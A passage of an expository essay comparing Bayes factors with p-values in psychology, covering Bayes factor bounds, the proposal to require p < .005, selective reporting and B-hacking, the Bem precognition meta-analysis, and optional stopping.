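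The conflict can arise with only a few hundred participants. With the standard normal prior, the three-way rule decides in favor of the null when p = .05 and the study has at least 415 participants. The same data are right at the threshold for declaring an effect under the p < .05 rule.

### The most that a p-value can be worth

A defender of p < .05 could object that all these conversions rest on one particular prior. Statisticians have therefore asked how large the Bayes factor could be if the prior were as favorable to the alternative as possible. If the prior has a single peak at zero and meets some technical conditions, the Bayes factor in a large sample can't exceed

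1 / (−e × p × ln p),

where e is 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015), in *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios*, call this the Bayes factor bound and recommend that researchers report it, since it needs no prior and anyone can calculate it from the p-value. For p = .05 the bound is 2.46. A study that just reaches significance can't pass a Bayes factor cutoff of 3 under any prior of this kind, and passing it requires a p-value below about .037.

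The Bayes factor can be larger only if the alternative need not be peaked at zero. The alternative that maximizes it is an effect exactly equal to the one observed, which gives a Bayes factor of exp(z²/2), or 6.83 at p = .05. Nobody could have specified that effect before seeing the data, so 6.83 is an upper bound, not the result of a reasonable analysis. It also assumes that the researcher knew the direction of the effect. If the alternative gives equal weight to the observed effect and an effect of the same size in the opposite direction, the Bayes factor drops to 3.4.

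| p-value | Prior peaked at zero | Observed effect in either direction | Observed effect exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| .05 | 2.46 | 3.4 | 6.83 |
| .01 | 8.0 | 13.8 | 27.6 |
| .005 | 13.9 | 25.7 | 51.4 |
| .001 | 53 | 112 | 224 |

Colquhoun (2019), in *A response to critiques of The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation*, puts the odds that p = .05 provides in favor of a real effect at about 3 to 1, rather than the 19 to 1 that people wrongly infer. Colquhoun calculates that p = .05 leaves a 5 percent chance of a false claim only if the effect had a probability of .87 before the study. The statisticians George Casella and Roger Berger thought such confidence quite normal, because researchers don't run experiments that they expect to fail half the time. Colquhoun answers that most bright ideas turn out to be wrong, and that few journals would publish a discovery if the researchers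 had to be almost certain of it in advance. The failed replications in psychology make Colquhoun's view more believable, at least for surprising claims.

### The proposal to require p below .005

If p = .05 is such weak evidence, the simplest remedy is a lower p-value cutoff. *Redefine statistical significance* (Benjamin, Berger and colleagues, 2017), a comment with 72 authors, proposed a cutoff of .005 for claims of new discoveries and the label "suggestive" for results between .005 and .05. The proposal did not cover replications or fields that already had stricter cutoffs, and Benjamin and colleagues did not want journals to use it to reject papers. Many of them preferred Bayes factors to p-values but thought researchers would accept a lower cutoff sooner than a new method.

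They chose .005 because it would greatly reduce the share of significant findings that are false and because it corresponds to stronger evidence in Bayes factors. By their account, p = .05 corresponds to Bayes factors of about 2.5 to 3.4, which the usual scales call weak, and p = .005 to Bayes factors of about 14 to 26, which the scales call substantial to strong. The low end of each range is the highest Bayes factor possible with priors peaked at zero, and the high end comes from a prior split evenly between the observed effect and an equal effect in the opposite direction. Johnson (2013) had already argued for .005 on similar grounds, starting from the premise that a significant finding should need evidence of at least 25 to 1.

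Benjamin and colleagues acknowledged that lowering the cutoff from p < .05 to p < .005 requires about 70 percent more participants to keep a power of .80. With the same sample size, power would fall from .80 to .50.

The following year, 88 researchers replied in *Justify your alpha* (Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues, 2018). They asked why a new p-value cutoff should line up with "equally arbitrary Bayes factor thresholds". They worried that larger original studies would leave less money for replications and discourage research on people who are hard to recruit, such as patients with rare conditions. They wanted researchers to choose a cutoff for each study and justify it before collecting data.

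Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a co-author of the proposal, and Quentin Gronau replied in *Redefine Statistical Significance Part XV*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles. They argued that a Bayes factor of 14 isn't arbitrary, because if the two hypotheses start out equally likely, it lowers the null's probability to about 7 percent, and few people would want to reject a hypothesis with a probability above 10 percent. They also noted that Lakens and colleagues agreed with the proposal's main point, that a single p-value near .05 is never strong evidence.

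Neither side settles whether the cutoffs are arbitrary. By the decision formula, a Bayes factor cutoff of 14 is right at even prior odds only if a false claim is 14 times as bad as a miss. Benjamin and colleagues, however, put the prior odds of an effect in psychology experiments at about 1 to 10. At those odds, a Bayes factor of 14 gives the effect a probability of only 58 percent, and 14 is the right cutoff only if a false claim is 1.4 times as bad as a miss. So Lakens and colleagues are right that the match with a verbal scale does not justify .005. But the case against .05 can be made from the bounds alone, which hold whatever a reader calls a Bayes factor of 2.46.

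The p < .005 cutoff is also less strict than it sounds, because the Bayes factor for a given p-value rarely reaches its upper bound. With the standard normal prior, p = .005 gives a Bayes factor of 9.3 for 20 participants, 4.9 for 100 and 1.6 for 1,000. A Bayes factor cutoff of 3 is more lenient than p < .005 in studies with fewer than about 285 participants, and stricter in larger ones. In most small studies, switching from p < .05 to a Bayes factor above 3 would therefore be a smaller change than the switch to p < .005 that Benjamin and colleagues proposed.

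Lakens and colleagues also objected that the match holds only for a two-sided test of the null hypothesis that the effect is exactly zero. This restriction matters more than Wagenmakers and Gronau allow when they reply that researchers nearly always use p-values that way. Suppose a researcher tests only whether an effect is positive or negative, and gives it a standard normal prior. By Pawel and Held's formula for this comparison, a study of 100 people passes a Bayes factor cutoff of 3 at a one-sided p-value of .25, which is far more lenient than .05. A Bayes factor cutoff is strict largely because the analysis sets aside a block of probability for an effect of exactly zero. Casella and Berger objected that this biases the analysis toward the null.

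The p-value's exaggeration of the evidence matters more in some studies than in others. Bayarri and colleagues compare two imaginary cancer trials. In one, doctors add steroids to standard chemotherapy. The steroids could easily do nothing, so an effect of exactly zero should get its own prior probability. In the other, doctors compare chemotherapy with a new radiation therapy. There is no reason to expect the two to be exactly equal, so the sensible question is which is better. Bayarri and colleagues say the p-value's exaggeration of the evidence is much less of a problem for that question.

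### What a lower p-value cutoff leaves out

Defenders of Bayes factors can accept the equivalence at each sample size and still object to a single lower p-value cutoff, because the equivalent p-value changes with sample size. A p-value cutoff of .0087 matches a Bayes factor cutoff of 3 only for 100 participants. It is too lenient for 1,000 participants and too strict for 20. *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (2026) shows that, in large samples, the z² at which a Bayesian should reject the null grows like the logarithm of n, whatever the shape of the prior, as long as the prior gives some weight to effects near zero. Each tenfold increase in participants adds about 2.3 to the required z², and the prior determines only the starting level.

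Users of p-values can make the same adjustment, although the conventional cutoff of .05 does not change with sample size. *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* (2024) describes software that finds the p-value cutoff matching a chosen Bayes factor at a given sample size, which avoids the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox. Researchers could do this without reporting a Bayes factor, but they would still use one to choose the cutoff, so a Bayesian can fairly claim that the Bayes factor is the reason for the adjustment.

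Bayesians also reply that a Bayes factor can favor the null. When z is zero, the formula gives a BF01 of √(1 + n), or about 10 for 100 participants. Under the three-way rule at that sample size, a p-value below .0087 leads to a decision for an effect, one above .118 leads to a decision for the null, and anything in between is undecided. With 20 participants the undecided range is much wider, from .019 to .35. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow a decision for the null. Lowering its cutoff to .005 wouldn't change that, and would produce more nonsignificant results for readers to misinterpret.

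### The objection that Bayes factors ignore error rates

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks the drawbacks outweigh these advantages. In *Severe Testing* (2025), she argues that data support a claim only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. That probability depends on results the study could have produced but didn't. A Bayes factor uses only the probability of the observed data, so Mayo argues that it can indicate strong evidence for a claim that nobody has tested properly.

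In one of Mayo's examples, 100 water temperatures average 152 degrees, with a standard error of 1, and the question is whether the true mean is above 150. The result gives good grounds for saying it is, since a mean of 150 would produce a lower average about 98 percent of the time. It gives no grounds for saying the mean is as high as 153, because a mean of 153 would produce a higher average 84 percent of the time. Yet the Bayes factor for exactly 153 over exactly 150 is 4.5, which passes a cutoff of 3. A careful Bayesian would reply that the comparison leaves out better alternatives, as one of the toast comparisons did. That answers the example, but it relies on the researcher choosing sensible models, and a reader can't tell from the 4.5 alone whether the researcher did.

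At a fixed sample size, a Bayes factor cutoff has a definite false positive rate, which is the equivalent p-value in the conversion table, so Mayo's claim that Bayes factors do not control error rates needs qualifying. For 100 participants and a cutoff of 3, the rate is .0087, much lower than p < .05 allows. However, researchers cannot set this rate directly, because it follows from the prior, the cutoff and the sample size. Shively and Walker see this as a reason to choose an acceptable false positive rate first and derive the Bayes factor cutoff from it.

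The Bayes factor cutoff's rate of missed effects is harder to defend. Suppose the true effect is 0.05 standard deviations and a study has 1,000 participants. The rule p < .05 detects the effect 35 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for a Bayes factor cutoff of 3 with the standard normal prior. The three-way rule wrongly accepts the null in 72 percent of studies. This does little harm if so small an effect has no practical importance. If the effect does matter, as a small reduction in deaths would, the standard prior led to the wrong conclusion, and the researcher needed one concentrated on small effects.

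Bayarri and colleagues argue that Bayes factors have a guarantee that should matter to a frequentist, someone who judges methods by their long-run error rates. Among studies of a true null in which a rule declares an effect, the average Bayes factor equals the rule's power, averaged over the prior, divided by its false positive rate. That ratio is how many times more often the rule declares an effect when one exists than when none does, so on average the reported Bayes factors do not overstate how well the test distinguishes the two cases. The prior affects which effect sizes the test detects best, but the guarantee holds even if the prior is poorly chosen.

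The guarantee assumes that the researcher settled on the hypothesis and the prior before looking at the data. Mayo's most serious example is a clinical trial that finds no benefit overall. The researcher then searches the patients by age, sex, education and medical condition until some subgroup seems to have improved, and calculates a Bayes factor for that subgroup alone. This Bayes factor is the same as if the researcher had planned the comparison from the start, even though a search through enough subgroups will nearly always turn up something. An unadjusted p-value for the subgroup would be just as misleading, but significance testers have standard corrections for multiple tests and a theoretical reason to apply them. A Bayesian can lower the prior odds for a hypothesis that came out of a search. Mayo considers this the wrong remedy, because the subgroup effect may be plausible even when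 the test of it is worthless.

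## Selective reporting

The subgroup search in Mayo's example is one form of selective reporting, which many methodologists blame more than the p-value itself for the failed replications. If they are right, replacing p-values with Bayes factors does not remove the main cause of those failures.

Ulrich Schimmack, the psychologist who writes Replication Index, argues that researchers hid results that missed the cutoff, so the published effects were inflated. This inflation distorts any statistic calculated from the published data, whether it is a p-value or a Bayes factor. In another post, Schimmack argues that with enough undisclosed tests, the proportion of false positives could reach 100 percent, whatever error rate the articles state.

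Bakker, van Dijk and Wicherts, in *The Rules of the Game Called Psychological Science*, report that around 96 percent of psychology papers that use significance tests have a significant main result, although the typical study is too small to succeed nearly that often. Researchers can produce such a record by leaving failed studies unpublished, but also by analyzing a single study flexibly. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn showed in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011) that freedom to choose what to measure, whom to exclude and when to stop lets a researcher find significant evidence for almost anything. Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018) describe how psychologists' worries then moved from the "file drawer" of unpublished studies to this kind of search, now known as p-hacking. Schmalz, Biurrun Manresa and Zhang, in *What Is a Bayes Factor?* (2021), define the Bayesian equivalent, "B-hacking",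 as trying different analyses and reporting only those with the biggest Bayes factors.

*Bayesian Bias Correction* (Etz, 2017) gives an example of how selective reporting exaggerates estimates. A study estimates an average of 17 with a standard error of 8, which is just significant. If journals print only significant results, every published estimate from such studies will exceed 16 in absolute value. If the true average is 4, the published estimates in the right direction will average about 19.5. A Bayes factor cutoff makes this exaggeration worse because it is stricter. With 100 participants and a standard normal prior, an estimate must exceed 21 to pass a cutoff of 3, and the published estimates will average about 24.

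### Simonsohn's simulation

In *Posterior-Hacking*, Simonsohn (2014) tested whether Bayes factors resist hacking by simulating experiments that compared groups with no real difference between them. The simulated researcher could test 20 people per group and add 10 more to each if the result missed the cutoff, pick among three outcome measures, drop an experimental condition, and drop outliers. Simonsohn counted how often the researcher reached p < .01 and how often they reached a Bayes factor above 3 with a default prior. At these sample sizes the two cutoffs are about equally strict for a planned test, so any large gap between the counts would have come from how the Bayes factor responds to hacking.

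The two cutoffs had similar false positive rates. The extra 10 people per group raised the rate for the p-value cutoff from 1 percent to 1.7 percent, and the rate for the Bayes factor cutoff was 1.8 percent. With all four tricks available, the researcher got p < .01 in 20.1 percent of the experiments and a Bayes factor above 3 in 20.8 percent.

A researcher who reported every test would have to run about 22 independent tests at the .01 level to have a 20 percent chance of at least one false positive. The same 22 tests would produce at least one p < .05 about two thirds of the time, so the Bayes factor cutoff does reduce false positives compared with the usual rule, but p < .01 reduces them equally well. The remaining error rate of 20.8 percent is still high. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true. Researchers would declare 187 false effects, and even if they also found all 100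 real ones, 65 percent of the declared effects would be false.

Simonsohn also returned to an experiment from the 2011 paper, in which students who listened to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" seemed to become 1.4 years younger. The researchers had deliberately produced this absurd result by peeking at the data, dropping a condition and choosing a convenient control variable. A Bayesian 95 percent interval supported it as strongly as the conventional interval did. The simulation is more relevant to cutoffs, however, because an interval is not a Bayes factor.

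### Why hidden attempts change the evidence

Hacking is a problem for Bayes factors as well as p-values, even though a Bayes factor uses only the probability of the observed data. *Of course Bayesian inference is susceptible to p-hacking* (Giordano, 2025) shows why in Bayesian terms.

Suppose an experiment measures an effect θ with some random error. A dishonest assistant repeats the experiment until the result x falls within a tiny distance ε of 20, then hands over that result alone. An ordinary Bayesian analysis with a very spread-out prior concludes that θ is about 20. But the assistant would have handed over a result of about 20 whatever θ was. The analysis should use the probability of x given both θ and the assistant's procedure. For any x in the chosen region, that is

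P(x | θ, selection) = P(x | θ) / P(a result lands in the region | θ).

If θ is far from 20, a result near 20 is improbable, so the numerator and denominator are both tiny. In a narrow region, their ratio is about 1/(2ε) for every θ. Since x is equally probable under all values of θ, it doesn't favor any of them, and the correct posterior is the prior. Giordano compares this to censoring, where an analyst must account for data that were never recorded.

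A result reported because it passed a cutoff still carries some information, since the cutoff admits a wide range of results, but often less than it seems. For example, a study of 100 people with a z-value of 2.8 has a Bayes factor of 4.8 in favor of an effect, using a standard normal prior on the effect size. That passes a cutoff of 3. If the researcher repeated the study until one attempt passed and reported only that one, the likelihood under the null and under each possible effect size has to be divided by the chance of passing. This correction lowers the Bayes factor to about 0.19, so the data favor the null by about 5 to 1. The Bayes factor drops because a large real effect would usually have produced a z-value well beyond the cutoff, whereas a null effect that passes by luck usually only just passes.

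Giordano describes the repeated experiments as measuring a different effect each time, but the derivation requires them to measure the same one. If a laboratory tests 20 unrelated ideas once each and publishes only the one with a Bayes factor of 4.8, that Bayes factor is correct, because failed tests of the other ideas are no evidence against this one. The reader only needs realistic prior odds, which are hard to form when all the published ideas seem to work. But if the unreported tests concern the same idea, as with Simonsohn's three outcome measures, leaving out their evidence makes the Bayes factor wrong.

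The belief that Bayesians are immune to selective reporting comes partly from a 1963 paper by Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage. They showed that the reason for ending data collection doesn't matter, but only if the stopping rule is sure to be satisfied eventually. As an exception, they imagined a naturalist who sees no lions drink at a watering hole because lions chase him away first. They admitted that they couldn't think of a serious example, but Giordano suggests that hacking is one. A Bayesian who knew about the hidden attempts could correct for them, as could a user of p-values, but the reader of a selectively reported paper doesn't know about them.

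### Choosing the prior after seeing the data

Bayes factors also give researchers a way to hack their results that p-values don't, because they have to judge which prior suits each study. Simmons and colleagues objected to Bayesian methods as a remedy for this reason, and because researchers can try the Bayesian analyses on top of all the usual ones.

Choosing the prior after seeing the data makes a Bayes factor cutoff easier to pass. With 100 participants and the standard normal prior, a result needs p below .0087 to pass a cutoff of 3. If the researcher can choose the width of the prior after seeing the data, p below .029 is enough. If the researcher can also decide afterwards that the theory predicted an effect in the observed direction, p below about .08 is enough, which makes the cutoff more lenient than p < .05. A reviewer would have no reason to object to the prior that achieves this,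 because it puts most of its weight on effects smaller than 0.3 standard deviations, which looks like a modest expectation.

Schimmack searched *Psychological Science* from 1990 to 2015 and found only two articles that used Bayes factors to support a predicted effect. One of them, by Krishna Savani and Aneeta Rattan, is an example of how much the prior can matter. Schimmack recalculated the Bayes factors for its six studies with a wide Cauchy prior.

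| Study | p-value | Bayes factor in the article | Bayes factor with a Cauchy prior of scale 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .027 | 12.8 | 2.1 |
| 2 | .014 | 28.0 | 2.9 |
| 3 | .028 | 9.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 | .006 | 39.5 | 6.4 |
| 5 | .011 | not reported | 3.0 (2.95) |
| 6 | .019 | 17.0 | 2.7 |

All five reported Bayes factors pass a cutoff of 3, but with the wide prior only Study 4's does. The wide prior is also a poor choice, since it puts half its probability on effects larger than one standard deviation. There is no evidence that Savani and Rattan chose their prior after seeing the results, but a reader can't tell whether they did.

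Schimmack's other test of this article addresses selection more directly. Chance alone should give z-values from separate studies a variance of at least 1. These six had a variance of 0.04, and a variance that low would occur about once in 1,000 times if the researchers had reported everything. Combining the studies gives a Bayes factor above 1.2 million, but if the six were selected, it is no more trustworthy than the separate Bayes factors.

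Konijn, van de Schoot and colleagues (2015) are more hopeful in *Possible Solution to Publication Bias Through Bayesian Statistics*. They blame publication bias largely on the yes-or-no decisions that p-values force on researchers, and think that degrees of support could help prevent it. But they warn against "BF-hacking" and joke that God would love a Bayes factor of 3.01 "nearly as much as" one of 2.99. Their remedy requires researchers to give up the cutoff, so it doesn't support using a cutoff of 3. Schmalz and colleagues fear that Bayes factors will become a ritual, as p-values did, and think the danger is greater because most psychologists have had little training in Bayesian methods.

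### Ninety experiments on precognition

The largest Bayes factor in this debate, 5.1 billion, favors precognition, which few scientists believe in. It comes from *Feeling the future* (Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues, 2016), which combined 90 experiments on whether people respond to random events before they happen. The experiments came from 33 laboratories in 14 countries and had 12,406 participants, and the average effect was 0.09 standard deviations. When only the 69 replications of Bem's own experiments were analyzed, the average effect was 0.06 and the Bayes factor was 3,853. Both Bayes factors far exceed 100, the highest boundary on Jeffreys's scale.

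Choosing a favorable prior doesn't explain these Bayes factors. Bem and colleagues used a narrow prior suited to small effects, but a prior ten times as wide still gave Bayes factors of 2 billion for all the experiments and 992 for the replications. So either precognition is real, or something made the combined results slightly too favorable.

With a large sample, even a slight reporting bias can produce a large Bayes factor for an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose there is no effect, but selective reporting shifts the average result by 0.05 standard deviations. With 100 participants, the expected z-value is only 0.5, and with the standard normal prior a result of that size favors the null by about 9 to 1. With 10,000 participants, the same bias gives a z-value of 5 and a Bayes factor of about 2,700 for an effect. More data strengthen the evidence that the average differs from zero, but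 don't show why it does. The comparison leaves out a third model, in which there is no effect and researchers report selectively, so a large Bayes factor over the null doesn't show that the model with an effect is good.

Gregory Francis and Schimmack had already argued that Bem's original results were too good to be true. Eight of the nine experiments published in 2011 were significant, which is improbable for effects that small in studies of that size and suggests that failed experiments or analyses went unreported. Bem and colleagues reply that Bem left out only one exploratory experiment, which he disclosed in the article and had described at a conference, and that he analyzed each experiment in two to four ways, with similar results. They also applied nine checks for bias to the whole database and report no serious problem on eight of them. By one of these checks, it would take 544 missing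 experiments with almost no effect to bring the average effect down to 0.01.

Their best evidence against a simple file drawer is that only 17 of the 90 experiments were significant, so many nonsignificant results had reached the database. But the bias could instead have come from researchers dropping results in the wrong direction or making favorable choices within studies. The ninth check, which estimates the effect a study with no sampling error would find, gave 0.01, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.05. A stricter version of one of the eight reassuring checks, designed to detect p-hacking to values well below .05, was inconclusive.

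The meta-analysis itself shows some of this flexibility. Bem and colleagues divided the experiments into "fast-thinking" and "slow-thinking" tasks after the fact. The effect was 0.11 for the fast tasks and 0.03 for the slow ones, which was not significant. They also showed that the main slow task gave stronger results once they removed one team's large online experiments. They argue that replications with Bem's software offer many of the safeguards of preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data. The software fixes the procedure, but it does not commit anyone to publishing the result. Schwarzkopf (2014), in *We should have seen this coming*, notes that most replications by researchers skeptical of precognition had failed.

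Lowering the prior odds is a poor defense against selective reporting. Bem and colleagues point out that one group of critics had set the odds against precognition at 10^20 to 1, so even a Bayes factor of 5.1 billion leaves them unconvinced. But a reader who starts at a million to one against should end at about 5,000 to 1 in favor. That reader should have doubted how the results were gathered and reported, and prior odds on precognition don't express that doubt.

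*Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (2025) reports a preregistered repeat of the experiment on erotic pictures, which Bem and colleagues had found the most reliable. This time the Bayes factor favored the null, by 38 in trials with real erotic rewards and by 40 in sham trials. The statistic worked well once the researchers had committed to an analysis. Nelson and colleagues contend that meta-analytic thinking makes false positives more common, and the precognition database shows how.

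### What verdicts for the null could change

Dienes (2016), in *How Bayes factors change scientific practice*, accepts that researchers can B-hack, and says that Bayes factors solve "some (but not all)" of the problems behind the crisis. Dienes mainly argues that because a Bayes factor can support the null, a study that finds no effect is as publishable as one that finds an effect, so researchers have less reason to push their data in one direction. Dienes also argues that Bayes factors are safe from hacking by optional stopping, a claim that needs separate treatment.

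Dienes also considers multiple tests, imagining six studies of whether references to "closing" make customers close a sale faster. Five use words or other cues and show no effect on average. The sixth uses hand gestures and gives a Bayes factor of 3.72. A significance tester would correct for six tests, but could get another answer by defining the set of tests differently. Dienes leaves the 3.72 uncorrected and uses all six studies to test the general theory. Together they give a Bayes factor of 0.30, which supports the null. This is a sensible way to treat the six studies, but it works only if the researcher reports them all. Dienes acknowledges that if only the gesture study is published, the Bayes factor can't make up for the missing five.

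The argument about temptation is a prediction about how researchers will behave, and it assumes that they value a verdict for the null. Someone testing a rival's theory may value one, but someone whose reputation rests on an effect still wants a Bayes factor above 3. A company that hopes to show its drug has no side effects wants a verdict for the null, and it can hack toward one, for example by widening the prior. With 100 participants and a z-value of 1.5, a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives a Bayes factor of 1.1, which is undecided. Increasing the standard deviation to 1 gives 0.30, a verdict for the null.

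Two sets of simulations support the idea that Bayes factors would leave fewer results unpublished. Francis reported in 2012 that Bayesian analysis can reduce publication bias and in some cases eliminate it. In 2021 the philosophers Felipe Romero and Jan Sprenger simulated repeated experiments that compared two groups, with either no difference between them or a difference of 0.41 standard deviations. They then pooled 25 published results. Under one publication rule, only results with p < .05 were published. Under the other, results with Bayes factors above 3 or below 1/3 were published, and only inconclusive results were left out.

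When journals published everything, the two regimes gave the same pooled estimates. With a file drawer and 36 people per group, the p-value regime gave an estimate of about 0.65 when the true difference was 0.41, while the Bayesian estimate was nearly correct. If researchers also hid results in the unexpected direction, the Bayesian estimate rose to about 0.5. The contrast was greatest when there was no effect and researchers hid results in the unexpected direction. The p-value regime then gave an estimate of about 0.55. The Bayesian estimate was only weakly positive, because studies with estimates near zero could count as evidence for the null and be published.

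The advantage depends on researchers and journals publishing those results in favor of the null. Romero and Sprenger acknowledge this, and note that nobody has systematically studied which Bayesian results researchers leave out. If only Bayes factors above 3 were published, the Bayesian regime would do worse than the p-value regime, because with 36 people per group a published estimate would have to exceed roughly 0.6, compared with 0.47 for p < .05. Journals can also reduce the bias without Bayes factors by publishing more nonsignificant results. Once they published 20 to 30 percent of them, the pooled estimates in the p-value regime were about as accurate as the Bayesian ones. The Bayesian regime also underestimates some small real effects, because small studies of those effects favor the null more often than the alternative.

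The simulated researchers in Romero and Sprenger also run only one analysis per study, which they either publish or don't. The simulation is therefore evidence that Bayes factors help with the file drawer problem, but it does not address Simonsohn's case, in which a researcher searches for a good result within one experiment.

To limit selective reporting, Dienes recommends preregistration, as do Nelson and colleagues, who doubt most statistical cures for publication bias. Suppose that nine of ten equally reasonable ways to analyze a data set give Bayes factors that support the null. A researcher who tries all ten can report the exception, but one who has to choose beforehand has a 90 percent chance of picking one of the nine. Because a preregistered analysis could still be the exception, Dienes also wants researchers to publish their data so that anyone can run the other nine.

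## Collecting data until the cutoff is reached

Even a researcher who reports everything can make a cutoff easier to pass by choosing when to stop collecting data. Sanborn and Hills, in *The Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*, cite a 2012 survey in which 58 percent of researchers admitted collecting more data after checking whether their results were significant, and 22 percent admitted stopping early because they had found the result they were looking for. Researchers often have good reasons for this practice, called optional stopping. Brain scans are expensive, for example, and patients in a trial shouldn't go on receiving the worse treatment. But with p-values, optional stopping raises the false positive rate unless the researcher corrects for it. Dienes and many other Bayesians hold that it does no harm to Bayes factors.

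### Peeking at p-values

A researcher who collects data in equal batches, tests all the data so far after each batch, and stops at the first p < .05 will sometimes reject a true null. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how often this happens.

| Number of looks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | .05 | .08 | .11 | .13 | .14 | .19 | .25 | .32 | 1 |

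A researcher who keeps collecting data until p < .05 is certain to reject a true null eventually, because the z-value keeps fluctuating however large the sample gets. Each time the study grows tenfold, the new participants outweigh the old ones and the z-value is largely a fresh draw from the same bell curve, so it eventually lands beyond ±1.96. A stricter cutoff such as p < .01 only delays this.

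Researchers who plan their looks at the data can correct for them. With five equally spaced looks, a standard method by the statistician Stuart Pocock keeps the overall false positive rate at 5 percent by requiring a p-value below .016 for significance at any look. Many clinical trials use corrections like this. A p-value of .03 at the last look is then not significant, although it would have been if the researcher had looked only once. Pawel and Held note that many practitioners find this hard to accept.

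### A limit on how often a Bayes factor misleads

Collecting data until a Bayes factor reaches a cutoff doesn't guarantee a false positive. If the null specifies the probability of every possible result, the chance that BF10 ever reaches a cutoff k when the null is true is at most 1/k, however often the researcher checks the data.

The proof takes only a few steps. Let B be the Bayes factor for the data so far, and let x be the next observation. Then

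new BF10 = B × P(x | alternative, data so far) / P(x | null).

If the null is true, x occurs with probability P(x | null), so the average of the ratio on the right is

If the null is true, each new observation x multiplies the Bayes factor for the alternative by 1 on average:

∑ P(x | null) × P(x | alternative, data so far) / P(x | null) = ∑ P(x | alternative, data so far) = 1.

On average, then, the next observation leaves the Bayes factor unchanged. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. In the card experiment, for example, a correct first guess has probability .55 under the prior on chances from .50 to .60. A correct guess moves the Bayes factor from 1 to .55/.50, or 1.10, and a wrong one moves it to .45/.50, or 0.90. If people are only guessing, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the average is 1.

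Suppose the researcher stops as soon as the Bayes factor reaches k, or after N participants if it never does. Since no step changes the average, the average Bayes factor at the end is still 1. Let q be the proportion of studies that reach k. Those studies contribute at least q × k to the average, and the others can't contribute less than zero. So q × k is at most 1, which means q is at most 1/k. This holds for any N, so it also covers a researcher who sets no maximum. The result is a case of Ville's inequality.

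For k = 3 the guarantee is weak, since it allows false positives in a third of all studies of true nulls. One of Sanborn and Hills's examples reaches this limit. It compares a model of a coin that lands heads three times in four with a model of a coin that lands tails three times in four. Each head multiplies the Bayes factor for the first model by 3, and each tail divides it by 3. Suppose the coin really favors heads, but the researcher wants to show that it favors tails and has a cutoff of 3. The researcher succeeds if tails ever outnumber heads, which has a probability of exactly 1/3. With a cutoff of 10, tails must lead by three, because a lead of two gives a Bayes factor of only 9. The probability of that is 1/27.

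In most realistic studies the false positive rate is well below 1/k, because researchers eventually run out of participants. With the standard normal prior, a cutoff of 3, and looks after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 people, the p-values equivalent to the cutoff are .019, .014, .011, .010 and .009. The chance of passing at least one look can't exceed their sum, so the false positive rate is at most 6.3 percent, compared with 14 percent for p < .05. Sanborn and Hills simulated the default t-test with a look after every participant from the 20th to the 200th, and false positives stayed below 1/k at cutoffs of 3, 10 and 100. Pawel and Held calculated the rate for a design modeled on a real drug trial with a cutoff of 10, where the bound is 10 percent. The rate stayed below 5 percent for every number of looks and every sample size they plotted.

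A Bayes factor cutoff limits the false positives caused by repeatedly checking the data because the z-value needed to reach it rises with sample size. The most extreme z-value that chance produces over the course of the study also rises, but more slowly.

The guarantee can fail if the null doesn't specify every parameter. For example, the null that men and women vote Democratic equally often covers every percentage the two groups could share, and the average Bayes factor may exceed 1 for some of those percentages. The null in a t-test also doesn't specify how much people vary. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, explain that the guarantee still holds there because the default t-test handles this variation with a special prior. They found that it also holds for the default tests in analysis of variance and regression, but not for the default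 test of a table of counts, which would be used for the voting question.

### What a Bayes factor means after early stopping

The bound concerns how often a rule goes wrong. Bayesians usually defend optional stopping on other grounds. Following Edwards, Lindman and Savage, they argue that the reason for ending data collection doesn't change what the data mean. The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder tested this claim by simulation in 2014, and de Heide and Grünwald repeated the test.

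Rouder simulated 20,000 experiments in which the null was true and 20,000 with a real effect, drawing the size of each effect from the standard normal prior. Each experiment continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 for either model, up to a maximum of 25 observations. Rouder then sorted the experiments by their final Bayes factor. If the Bayes factor is accurate, real effects should be 3.5 times as common as true nulls among experiments that end near 3.5. They were, apart from simulation error, and the ratios at other final values also matched. The agreement was as good as in experiments with a fixed sample of 10.

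The stopping rule doesn't change the Bayes factor, because whether to stop depends only on the data. The probability that an experiment produces a particular series of observations and then stops is the probability of the series under the model, multiplied by 1 if the rule ends the experiment there and by 0 if not. This factor is the same for both models, so it cancels when one probability is divided by the other. The argument requires the researcher to analyze every observation, so it doesn't cover selective reporting, such as discarding an unpromising start and beginning again.

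Rouder's result and the 1/k bound are consistent. Suppose again that researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and that each researcher collects data until the Bayes factor reaches 3, however long that takes. They will find essentially all 100 real effects and up to 300 false ones, so as many as 75 percent of their findings may be false. A reader who starts with odds of 1 to 9 for a real effect and multiplies them by 3 also concludes that the null has a probability of 75 percent. If the researchers instead sampled without limit until p < .05, they would declare an effect in all 1,000 cases, and significance would not distinguish real effects from false ones. The Bayes factor can still be interpreted in the usual way when researchers stop at a cutoff, but a cutoff of 3 is a poor filter for improbable hypotheses.

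### When the true effect doesn't follow the prior

Sanborn and Hills accept that the Bayes factor is correct whatever the stopping rule. But they worry that if the stopping rule can change the size or even the direction of the evidence, some ambitious researchers will use it to get the result they want, because academics are rewarded for publishing.

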